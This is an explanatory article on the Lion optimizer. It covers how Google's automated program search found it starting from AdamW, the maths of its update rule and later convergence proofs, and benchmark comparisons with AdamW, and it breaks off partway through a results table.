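# Google's Lion optimizer: a training algorithm found by automated program search

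## How Google's program search found Lion

Lion, loosely short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum", is an algorithm for training neural networks. Chen, Liang and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, published it in February 2023 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Unlike most such algorithms, it came from an automated search. The team wrote software that generated hundreds of thousands of short programs and scored them on small training jobs. They then cut one of the best programs down to a rule of a few lines.

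### Training, optimizers and AdamW

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated steps. At each step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change to the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) explains that the weakness of this rule is that it uses the same learning rate for every weight, although gradients in different parts of a language model can differ greatly in size.

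AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, deals with this by keeping two running averages for every weight. One is the momentum, an average of past gradients in which older ones count for less. The other averages the squares of past gradients and so tracks how large they tend to be. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ for the weights, the rule is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

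$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (by default 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly old values fade from the two averages. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight whose gradients are always large moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are always small. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. AdamW differs from the method it is based on, introduced in Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014), by applying weight decay separately from the gradient.

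Ranganath still treats AdamW as the reference optimizer for language models, and *AdamPM* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Adam family as the dominant choice for pre-training. However, according to *MeqMuon* (2026), the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with a newer optimizer, Muon.

The main complaint about AdamW is its memory use. Ranganath counts up to 16 bytes per weight in a typical set-up: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a high-precision copy of the weight, and four for each of the two running averages that AdamW keeps. The averages therefore take up half of the total. For a model with 13 billion weights, they come to about 97 GiB, according to *Gefen* (2026). Dropping one of them would save a quarter of the 16 bytes.

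An optimizer can also save time by reaching the same error in fewer steps, which means fewer hours on expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at around $5 billion, roughly a tenth of which went on the final training runs of released models. Bills have since grown. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Saving even a few per cent of the training part of such sums would cover the cost of a lot of program search.

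### Optimizers as short programs

The Lion project's direct forerunner was *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which involved some of the same people. *AutoML-Zero* evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, though on toy tasks. Chen and colleagues searched only for an optimizer and wanted one that would work on full-sized models.

Every candidate in Google's search is a function that runs once per training step. It takes the weights, the gradient, the current value of the learning-rate schedule and two extra variables, which start at zero and carry over between steps. It returns the change to the weights and new values for the two extra variables. AdamW has this form, with its running averages as the two extra variables. No candidate can therefore store more than AdamW does, and a candidate that needs only one of these variables stores less.

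Inside the function is a list of assignments, as long as the search cares to make it. Each assignment applies one mathematical function to existing variables or constants. The main text of the paper counts 45 available functions and the appendix 43; they include square roots, logarithms, trigonometric functions, the sign operation (which replaces a number by +1 or −1), vector lengths and dot products. One of them, linear interpolation, matters later:

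$$\text{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)\,x + a\,y$$

The programs can call a linear interpolation function, which computes a running average in a single line. Chen and colleagues also tried conditionals, loops and user-defined functions in early experiments, but left them out because they saw no improvement.

Even this simple language allows a huge number of programs. Leaving constants aside, Chen and colleagues estimate the number as $n_f^{\,l}\, n_v^{\,n_a l}$, for $n_f$ functions, $n_v$ variables, $n_a$ arguments per statement and $l$ statements. With 45 functions, five variables, two arguments per statement and ten statements, that is about $3\times10^{30}$. Almost all of these programs are useless as optimizers. When the team scored more than 2 million randomly generated programs on a task that required little compute, the best one still performed well below AdamW.

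### Copy, mutate, discard the oldest

The search therefore started from a working optimizer, with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the software picked two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, made one random change to the copy, scored the result and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest program. Because it removed programs by age rather than score, a good program lasted only through its descendants. Earlier automated searches at Google had used this method, called regularized evolution, and *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023) describes its general form.

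A mutation inserts a random statement, deletes one, or alters one argument of an existing statement. If the argument is a constant, the software either draws a new value or multiplies the old one by $2^a$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is usually between 1/2 and 2, so the search can tune settings such as the learning rate while it changes the rest of the program.

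The search edits programs one step at a time, but a substantial change may take several edits, and the first few may do nothing by themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore let programs keep dead statements, which have no effect on the output, as material for later changes. Dead statements accumulated, and in five runs of 300,000 programs each, they made up about 70% of all statements by the end.

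One of the two methods that kept the search's computation manageable was a check for invalid programs. Before running a program, the software traced the type and shape of every variable through it. If any were incompatible, the software mutated the parent program again until it produced a valid one. In early experiments without this check, so many programs were invalid that the search made no progress.

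The second device is a cache of scores from earlier programs. Evolution produces many programs that look different but do the same thing, as Gillard and colleagues found across several kinds of search. They detected these duplicates by running each candidate on a few fixed inputs and using the outputs as a fingerprint. The Lion search uses a symbolic fingerprint instead. The software gives each input and function a code, then combines the codes statement by statement until it has one for the outputs. Renaming variables or adding statements that don't affect the outputs leaves this code unchanged. When a new program's code is already in the table, the software reuses the old score and skips the training run. By the end of a search this happened about 89% of the time, which cut the computation needed roughly tenfold.

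### The price, and what the money bought

The search scored each candidate program by using it to train a deliberately tiny model. The vision version of this proxy task used a three-layer vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches. It trained on a tenth of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with each image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The language version used a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 3,000 and passages of 32 tokens. Each training run took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an early generation of Google's AI chips. The score was the vision model's accuracy or how well the language model predicted text, measured on held-out data.

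One search experiment occupied 100 of these chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which the cache left 20,000 to 30,000 for the chips to run. (The numbers fit together: 7,200 chip-hours is room for 21,600 evaluations of 20 minutes.)

The result of any single experiment depended heavily on luck, so Chen and colleagues ran five from the AdamW starting point. When a search stalled, after about 300,000 programs, they restarted it from the best program so far, and scores rose again. They estimated that the whole procedure took about 3,000 TPU v2 days, the equivalent of ten experiments. That figure excludes the larger tests that came afterwards and cannot cover the 50 runs behind their study of overfitting, so the whole project must have used much more compute.

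Google compared the search with two baselines, each given four times the search's compute. One sampled random programs, and the other used evolution to change only the constants in AdamW. The search clearly beat both. The second comparison is more informative because random programs are a weak baseline, and because it shows that the search did more than find better settings for an existing optimizer. However, these results are for the proxy task, and a high score there did not reliably predict performance on larger tasks.

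### Overfitting to the small tasks

Chen and colleagues wanted an optimizer for training jobs more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies. Some of these jobs took days on 512 chips of a newer generation. But a program can do well on a three-layer network by exploiting some quirk of three-layer networks. To see how often this happened, the researchers took the best programs from successive points of a search and tested them on a meta-validation task, a training job about 500 times the size of the proxy.

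In one run, the search began to overfit about 15% of the way through, when results on the larger task started to decline while the score on the proxy task kept climbing. In another run, this happened only at about 90%, and the best program from that run did better on the larger task. Across 50 runs, half began to overfit early, and the rest did so at widely spread later points. Runs that overfitted later tended to yield better programs, but this pattern gives no way to tell in advance which runs will be good.

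To address this, the researchers tested programs on progressively larger tasks. Programs with high proxy scores went on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. This eliminated most of the weak candidates before the tests that needed the most compute. Chen and colleagues don't report how many programs entered the process or survived each stage, so it is unclear how rare a program like Lion's ancestor was.

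### From 21 statements to Lion

The selected program had 21 statements before its return line. The table covers them roughly in order, in ordinary notation. $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient, $lr$ for the learning-rate value, and $m$ and $v$ for the two extra variables.

| Raw program | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Shrink $g$ if its overall length exceeds $lr$ | People removed it |
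| Shrink $m$ in the same way | Software removed it: a later line overwrites $m$ |
| Take the square root of 0.627, then its hyperbolic tangent | Software removed both lines |
| Compute the sign of $v$, then $v - v$ | Software removed both lines |
| Replace $g$ by its arcsine | People removed it |
| $m \leftarrow 0.1\,g + 0.9\,v$ | Kept |
| $v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m$ | Kept, in merged form |
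| Multiply $lr$ by 0.000217 | Became the adjustable learning rate |
| Square $m$, take the root, divide $m$ by it | Became one sign operation |
| Add $0.46\,w$, scaled by $lr$, to the update | Became adjustable weight decay |
| Square the root again | Software removed it |
| Replace $m$ by the hyperbolic cosine of the update | People removed it |
| Overwrite $lr$ with two unrelated constants | Software removed both lines |

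The automatic clean-up works backwards from the outputs and removes every statement they do not depend on. This removed eight of the 21 lines. It cannot judge whether the remaining statements matter. For example, the software kept the hyperbolic cosine because its result is one of the outputs, but the next training step overwrites that value before using it. Chen and colleagues noticed this and deleted the line.

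The arcsine and the shrinking of the gradient, by contrast, do affect training. The team removed both after seeing no drop in quality, but published no figures for that test. The arcsine's removal is unsurprising, because the function leaves small numbers almost unchanged. Shrinking an unusually large gradient matters more, because it limits how much one bad batch can disturb the running average.

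The sign operation came from three statements. The program squares $m$, takes the square root and divides $m$ by the result:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m \cdot m}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \text{sign}(m)$$

Like AdamW, the raw program divides momentum by a square root, but the search replaced AdamW's long-run average of squared gradients with the square of the momentum. The program therefore divides momentum by its own size, which gives +1 when the momentum is positive and −1 when it is negative. It also calls the sign function explicitly in one of the dead lines, which don't affect the result.

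With the sign in place, the second stored variable has no purpose. The value of $m$ at the end of a step is never used, and $v$ is simply a running average of gradients that the program updates in two moves. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the two moves collapse into one:

$$v_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) - 0.1\,g = 0.99\,v + 0.01\,g$$

Rename $v$ as the momentum $m$, call the temporary blend $c$, and the result is Lion:

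$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Chen and colleagues describe the two constants as equivalent to about 0.99, but they do not multiply them out. The cleaned-up program in the paper shows the constants as 0.899 and 1.109, which multiply to 0.997. The raw program has them in full, as 0.89999998 and 1.10913, which multiply to 0.998. A running average with a factor of 0.99 reaches back about 100 steps, and one with 0.998 reaches back about 560, so old gradients fade more than five times as fast in the published rule as in the program that won the search.

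The rounding doesn't weaken the evidence for Lion, because Google's large-scale tests used the rounded rule, with 0.98 in place of 0.99 for language models. The paper's statement that the search discovered Lion's default settings is true of 0.9, but 0.99 came as much from a person's rounding as from the search.

### What the machine did and what people did

Starting from AdamW and without hints, the program search found the core of Lion's update rule, which takes the sign of a blend of gradient and momentum and uses one factor for the blend and another for the stored average. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier automated searches for optimizers could not have found the separate factor for the stored average because they kept the momentum's own update fixed. Still, the search started fairly close to Lion. Liu shows in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that AdamW with its averaging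 switched off is already a pure sign rule.

Researchers set up the search by choosing AdamW as the starting program, writing the list of available functions, fixing the number of memory slots, and designing the proxy tasks and the selection funnel. They chose Lion from several programs the search found because it was simple and used little memory, as well as for its scores. They then pruned the program and rounded its constants.

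Chen and colleagues list other optimizers from the search in an appendix, and these show how the set-up shaped the results. With less training data in the proxy task, the search tended towards programs that guard against overfitting; one of them scales its weight decay by the dot product of weights and gradient. Shorter searches tended to give simple variants of AdamW. One of these variants tracks squared gradients in the same way as AdaGrad, an optimizer published in 2011, and another resembles AdaBelief, a human design from 2020. These rediscoveries are evidence that the method finds optimizers that work, but they also suggest that the search space contained many ideas people had already had.

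Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space limits what the search can find. It was inspired by popular methods that use only gradients, which biases the search towards similar methods. It also lacks the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimizers, which also use information about how the gradient changes. They list two other limitations: the discovered program had to be simplified by hand, and the search takes a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) more bluntly calls symbolic search inefficient. It cites Lion's 30,000 evaluations for a single run, even though the search started from AdamW, whereas systems that ask a language model to propose candidates generally evaluate tens.

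## How Lion changes a model's weights, and what theory explains

For a single weight $w$ with gradient $g$ and momentum $m$, and with $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, one step of Lion is

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big)$$

$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves each weight a fixed distance $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the sign of the blend $c$. It then mixes the new gradient into the momentum, giving it a tenth of the share it had in $c$.

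### One step in numbers

If a weight is $w = 0.5$, its momentum is $m = 0.02$ and its gradient is $g = -0.3$, with learning rate $\eta = 0.0001$ and weight decay $\lambda = 1$, then the blend of momentum and gradient is $c = 0.018 - 0.03 = -0.012$, whose sign is −1. The new weight is $0.5 - 0.0001 \times (-1 + 0.5) = 0.50005$, and the new momentum is $0.0198 - 0.003 = 0.0168$.

The positive momentum means that recent gradients were mostly positive and Lion had been lowering the weight. One strong negative gradient reversed the step, but the momentum stayed positive. If the next gradient returns to 0.02, the weight starts falling again. With these constants, a gradient reverses the step only if it opposes the momentum and is more than nine times its size.

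A gradient of −30 would have moved the weight to the same place, 0.50005. Its size still matters later, because Lion uses the gradient's full value, not just its sign, when it updates the momentum. The momentum would become −0.28, and even if every later gradient were 0.02, Lion would keep raising the weight for about another 260 steps. The raw program from Google's search limited this effect by shrinking oversized gradients, but the published rule does not.

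### Memory, speed and settings

Lion stores one average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Chen and colleagues give the example of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million weights. At a batch size of 4,096 images, training it took at least 16 TPU v4 chips with AdamW and only 8 with Lion. This example probably makes Lion's memory saving look larger than it is. At four bytes per weight, the second average takes up about 350 megabytes, a small share of a modern chip's memory, so AdamW must have nearly fit on 8 chips. The saving matters more for models with billions of weights.

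Lion also skips AdamW's squares, square roots and divisions. In Google's experiments, it usually completed 2 to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor, which saves memory by compressing the average of squared gradients. The gain varied with the task, the code and the hardware.

Lion needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW. AdamW divides the momentum by the typical size of the gradient, which usually gives a number below 1, while Lion always uses +1 or −1. Google's team often set Lion's learning rate to a tenth of AdamW's, although across their experiments it ranged from 2.5 to about 27 times smaller than the baseline's. Each step shrinks a weight $w$ by $\eta\lambda w$, so when the learning rate $\eta$ is lower, the weight decay $\lambda$ has to be higher to keep the same effect. For one ViT-B/16 run, the team used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$ with AdamW, and $\eta = 0.0001$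 and $\lambda = 10$ with Lion.

### Why Lion has two averaging constants

Taking the sign was not new. Signum, the momentum version of a 2018 method called signSGD, averages the gradients with a single constant $\beta$ and steps against the sign of that average:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(m)$$

Lion can respond quickly to a new gradient and still keep a long average, but Signum has to compromise between the two because it has only one constant. In the worked example, Signum with $\beta = 0.99$ gets a momentum of 0.0168 and keeps lowering the weight despite the strong new gradient. With $\beta = 0.9$ it gets −0.012 and raises the weight, as Lion does, but this negative value is also its stored average. If the gradients went back to 0.02, Signum would raise the weight for four more steps before lowering it again.

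Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a single constant.

| Optimizer | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sign of momentum, one constant of 0.9 | 79.54% |
| Sign of momentum, one constant of 0.99 | 79.90% |
| AdamW | 80.12% |
| Lion | 80.77% |

Without the second constant, Lion did slightly worse than AdamW instead of better. The same was true on the smaller ViT-S/16, and Lion also beat single-constant versions on a language task at three model sizes. Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that both reduced versions did worse than all five hand-designed baselines, because on ViT-B/16 the version with 0.99 scored just above one of them, AMSGrad (79.85%). They also tried only two values of the constant on images, so a value in between might have closed part of the gap.

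### A limit on the size of every weight

In October 2023, eight months after Google's paper, Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion with weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ minimises the loss subject to every weight staying between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

For a single weight, the limit follows from rearranging the update:

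$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\text{sign}(c)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. A weight between these limits therefore stays between them, and a weight outside them moves closer at every step.

With $\lambda = 10$, the limit is 0.1. Suppose a weight is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.0001. In each step, weight decay lowers the weight by 0.0003 and the sign term can raise it by at most 0.0001, so the weight falls. At 0.1 the two effects are equal. If the loss is lowest at 0.3, the weight settles at 0.1, the nearest value allowed. If the loss is lowest at 0.05, the weight settles around 0.05, with the sign term raising it in about three steps out of four to offset the decay. A conventional penalty on squared weights would instead pull the final value towards zero in both cases.

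The proof for a whole network is harder, because momentum can carry the weights past a low point and make the loss rise for a while. The Texas group found a different quantity that never rises once all the weights are within the limit. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function. With $f$ for the loss and $\kappa$ for a positive constant, it has the form

$$H = f(w) + \kappa \sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda\, w_i m_i\big)$$

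No term in the sum can be negative while $|w_i| \le 1/\lambda$. A term is zero only if the momentum is zero or the weight is at the limit towards which the momentum pushes it. The result is exact for infinitely small steps and noise-free gradients. Finite steps add an error that shrinks with the learning rate.

In an experiment with ResNet-18, a small image network, and $\lambda = 10$, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. Without weight decay, they kept growing. The group advises choosing the largest $\lambda$ that still allows the best weights, since a tighter limit speeds up convergence until it excludes good solutions.

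How much this matters depends on the settings. The limit can hardly have influenced the largest language model that Google's team trained from scratch with Lion, which had 7.5 billion weights. That run used $\lambda = 0.01$, which puts the limit at 100, far above the usual size of a weight. Over the run's roughly 100,000 steps, weight decay alone could have shrunk a weight by only about 10%.

Other optimizers also limit the size of the weights. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that any optimizer with updates of limited size and separate weight decay keeps the weights within some bound, though it may not find the lowest loss there. They also cite earlier work that interprets AdamW similarly, provided that AdamW converges. The constraint alone therefore can't explain any advantage Lion has over AdamW.

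### How fast Lion converges

Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, proved a bound on how quickly the gradient shrinks. For a model with $d$ weights and a run of $K$ steps, the average size of the gradient is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}}$$

The gradient's size here means the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. A small gradient shows that training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be the lowest point. When the limit on the weights matters, the proof replaces the gradient's size with a measure that also falls to zero if the only way to reduce the loss is to cross the limit.

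The proof makes the standard assumptions that the gradient changes smoothly as the weights change, that batch gradients are correct on average, and that their noise has limited variance. It also makes the settings depend on the length of the run, so as $K$ grows, the learning rate falls and both averaging constants move towards 1.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$, which is large for a model with billions of weights, mostly reflects how the gradient is measured. A sum of absolute values can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the gradient's ordinary length, and Dong and colleagues found ratios of about that order in image and language models. No method of this kind can improve on the $K^{1/4}$ dependence on the number of steps under the same assumptions.

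However, plain gradient descent on random batches has the same guaranteed rate, and its results can be very different from Lion's in practice. When Dong and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Small for 50,000 steps, the logarithm of its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a separate text collection was 3.28 with Lion and 7.89 with gradient descent. Since methods with equal rates can differ this much, equal rates can't settle whether Lion or AdamW is better. Dong and colleagues did not test AdamW.

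The proof also doesn't show that the second averaging constant helps. Dong and colleagues get their cleanest bound by setting the two constants equal, and this turns Lion into Signum with weight decay. In Google's ablation, this change removed Lion's advantage.

Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, obtain the same rate on one machine and extend it to many. In the distributed version, each machine keeps its own momentum and sends its blend $c$ to a central server, which adds the blends and returns only the sign of each sum, using one bit per weight. With $n$ machines the bound becomes $\sqrt{d}/(nK)^{1/4}$, so using 16 machines halves it, even if they hold different kinds of data. Jiang and Zhang also analyse versions that send one bit per weight in both directions.

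Adding a correction for noise to the momentum improves the single-machine rate to $\sqrt{d}/K^{1/3}$. Halving the bound then takes eight times as many steps instead of 16. The correction requires a second gradient at each step, calculated on the current batch with the previous weights, and the improved rate depends on a stronger smoothness assumption.

### Lion and Muon as one family

The Texas group analyzes a wider family of optimizers, Lion-$\mathcal{K}$, which replaces Lion's sign operation with the slope of any convex (bowl-shaped) function $\mathcal{K}$. If $\mathcal{K}$ adds up the absolute values of its inputs, its slope is the sign and the optimizer is Lion. If $\mathcal{K}$ is half the sum of their squares, applying the slope leaves the blend unchanged, and without weight decay the result is Nesterov momentum, a method from 1983.

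In 2025, Chen, Li and Liu showed that Muon belongs to the same family. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. For Muon, $\mathcal{K}$ is the sum of the singular values, and the matching operation sets every nonzero singular value of the blended momentum to 1. With weight decay, Muon therefore minimises the loss while keeping each layer's largest singular value at or below $1/\lambda$.

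These limits can differ greatly. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, all equal to 0.1, satisfies Lion's limit for $\lambda = 10$, yet its largest singular value is 100. Muon with the same $\lambda$ would limit that value to 0.1. The shared mathematics lets researchers carry proofs from one optimizer to the other, but it doesn't imply that the two train equally well.

### Does the sign help by adding noise?

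Google's team had explained Lion's results differently, suggesting that the sign operation adds noise to the updates and that this noise helps the model do well on new data. The idea is plausible for weights whose blend $c$ fluctuates around zero. AdamW would barely move such a weight, while Lion moves it by a full step in a nearly random direction.

Chen and colleagues report that a ViT-B/16 trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was more accurate on held-out images (77.44% against 75.48%). When they added random noise to the finished weights, the training loss rose to 3.74 for the AdamW model and only 1.37 for the Lion model. This suggests that Lion had reached a flatter region, where small changes to the weights increase the loss less. Many researchers associate flat regions with better performance on new data.

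These results fit the explanation but don't isolate the sign as the cause. Larger weights could also explain them, because noise of a fixed size does less harm to a network with larger weights, and the paper does not compare weight sizes. The ablation fits Google's explanation less well, because both single-constant versions also took signs and still scored below AdamW. That test used heavily altered training images, which already help against overfitting and may have reduced the benefit of noise. Even so, the sign alone does not seem to be enough.

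### A theory that came after the discovery

Google selected Lion without relying on any proof. Lizhang Chen and colleagues call it surprising that a program found by automated search has such a rich theory, and leave open whether this is a coincidence or a product of the search space. Part of the answer is that the search started from AdamW, which already had separate weight decay, and any rule that combines such decay with steps of fixed size limits the weights. This doesn't explain why Lion's momentum also leads to the lowest loss Lion can reach within that limit. Chen and colleagues found their Lyapunov function by working backwards from inequalities, with some guesswork, and say they still lack an intuitive picture of the dynamics.

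They also tried replacing the sign with gentler operations from the same family. The original sign worked best for a vision transformer and for GPT-2, but the ranking was reversed on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. They note that this fits Lion's origin, since Google's search used transformers.

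## Controlled tests of Lion against AdamW

The difference between transformers and older image networks also appeared in Google's own tests. Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Network | Altered training images | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.34% | 76.45% |
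| Mixer-B/16 | No | 68.12% | 70.11% |
| ViT-S/16 | No | 76.12% | 76.70% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| CoAtNet-3 | Yes | 84.45% | 84.87% |

Lion beat AdamW by about two points on ViT-B/16 and on Mixer-B/16, which processes image patches without attention, but by only 0.1 points on ResNet-50. Distorting and blending the training images cut the gain on ViT-B/16 to 0.65 points. Google's AdamW scores for the two CoAtNets in the test, which combine transformer and convolutional layers, came within 0.1 points of the published figures, so the AdamW baseline does not look weak.

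The batch size favoured Lion, however. Every network except ResNet-50 trained on 4,096 images at a time. In a separate test on ViT-B/16 with altered images, Lion did best at that size and AdamW did best at 256. AdamW can therefore score higher than the 80.12% in the table, and some of the 0.65-point gap comes from the choice of batch size. At about 32,000 images per batch, the gap widened to 2.5 points (77.9% against 75.4%). A company that spreads each batch over hundreds of chips has good reason to compare optimizers at large batch sizes, but someone with a single machine should expect less from Lion. Chen and colleagues think Lion probably has no advantage with batches smaller than 64 images.

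The same paper compares Lion with two earlier products of automated search, PowerSign and AddSign. They scored 78.95% and 78.50% on ViT-B/16 with altered images, below AdamW and every other hand-designed optimizer in the comparison. Of the three, only Lion beat the hand-designed optimizers on this task.

### Google's larger tests

Google's paper reports that Lion cut pre-training compute by up to five times on JFT, the company's private collection of labelled images, but this figure compares two different networks. A ViT-L/16 trained with Lion matched a ViT-H/14, which has twice as many weights, trained with AdamW. It used a third of the compute to do so on two versions of the ImageNet test and a fifth on another. When both optimizers trained the same network, Lion raised final ImageNet accuracy from 87.72% to 88.50% on ViT-L/16 and from 88.55% to 89.09% on ViT-H/14. Some evidence also points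 to a large saving on a single network. A ViT-L/16 that another Google team had trained for 4 million steps with AdamW still trailed one trained for 1 million steps with Lion, although the AdamW result came from an older run.

Lion's best-known result came from BASIC-L, a model that matches images with text. Replacing Adafactor with Lion raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet, without any training on ImageNet labels, from 85.7% to 88.3%, two points above the previous record. Lion was used in two successive stages of training, so the gain may have built up over both. In a simpler test against AdamW, the team trained only the text half of such a model and kept the image half fixed. Lion beat AdamW by 0.7 to 1.1 points across three model sizes.

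The team also tested image generation by training diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures, Lion reached an FID of 4.1, against 4.7 for AdamW. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Lion matched AdamW's final score after 440,000 steps, 2.3 times fewer than AdamW needed. On a smaller version of Google's text-to-image system Imagen, Lion did not clearly improve the base model but did improve the model that enlarges the pictures.

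The language results depend heavily on scale. On two public text collections, with models of 110 to 731 million weights, Lion needed between half and two thirds as many steps as AdamW in the cases for which the paper gives a speedup. Google then compared Lion with Adafactor on models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of its own data, and saw no difference in perplexity at any point in training. Lion's models scored slightly better on downstream tasks, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on text generation and 0.4 to 0.7 on language understanding, but Chen and colleagues call perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe these larger runs as a victory over AdamW.

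Nobody outside Google can repeat the tests on JFT, BASIC-L, Imagen or the large language models, because the data are private. These tests include Lion's most impressive gains and two of the three cases in which Google found it about level with AdamW. The third case, a fill-in-the-blank language task, used public text. Chen and colleagues point out that all three involve very large, high-quality datasets, which they think reduce the differences between optimizers. If they are right, Lion's advantage is smallest in the most expensive kind of training.

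### The first outside comparisons

Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* that inventors usually know how to tune their own method better than its rivals. The inventors of Sophia, an optimizer that estimates how sharply the loss curves, found Lion slightly worse than AdamW on a model of 355 million weights, and Sophia better than both. Two comparisons by researchers who were not promoting an optimizer of their own found smaller differences. According to Schlotthauer and colleagues, Kaddour and colleagues (2023) got roughly equal results from AdamW, Lion and Sophia on two small language models, except on a few tasks where AdamW was clearly ahead. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between Lion and Adam on models of 150 million to 1.2 billion weights.

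Schlotthauer and colleagues, at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, ran a larger test, training models of 2.7 billion weights on 60 billion tokens with AdamW, Lion and Sophia. Tuning at that size would have taken too much compute, so they tried 365 combinations of settings on models of 50 million weights, separately for each optimizer and network design. They then transferred the best settings to the larger models with a scaling method that keeps the ideal learning rate nearly constant as a network grows.

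In the runs that used each token once, Lion's loss fell fastest at first, but AdamW's was lowest by the end. Lion's run took the least time. AdamW also produced the most accurate models on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, both in these runs and in others that repeated a smaller dataset five times. The group could do only a few full-sized runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Still, each batch held 4 million tokens, so if large batches were enough to give Lion an advantage, it should have appeared in these runs.

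### What a well-tuned AdamW does to the comparison

Wen, Hall and colleagues (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2026) argue that many new optimizers have looked good because their inventors compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. The Stanford team showed that, for a model of about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A twofold speedup over the original recipe may therefore be due entirely to AdamW's poor tuning.

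Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted, which for Lion were the learning rate and the constant for its stored average.

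The table gives final losses on held-out web text, with AdamW first and Lion second. The data multiples are relative to a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

| Model size | 1× data | 2× data | 4× data | 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 / 3.552 | 3.409 / 3.409 | 3.322 / 3.331 | 3.262 / 3.252 |
| 300 million | 3.264 / 3.268 | 3.166 / 3.170 | 3.094 / 3.100 | 3.043 / 3.046 |
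| 520 million | 3.110 / 3.108 | 3.023 / 3.029 | 2.958 / 2.965 | 2.913 / 2.915 |

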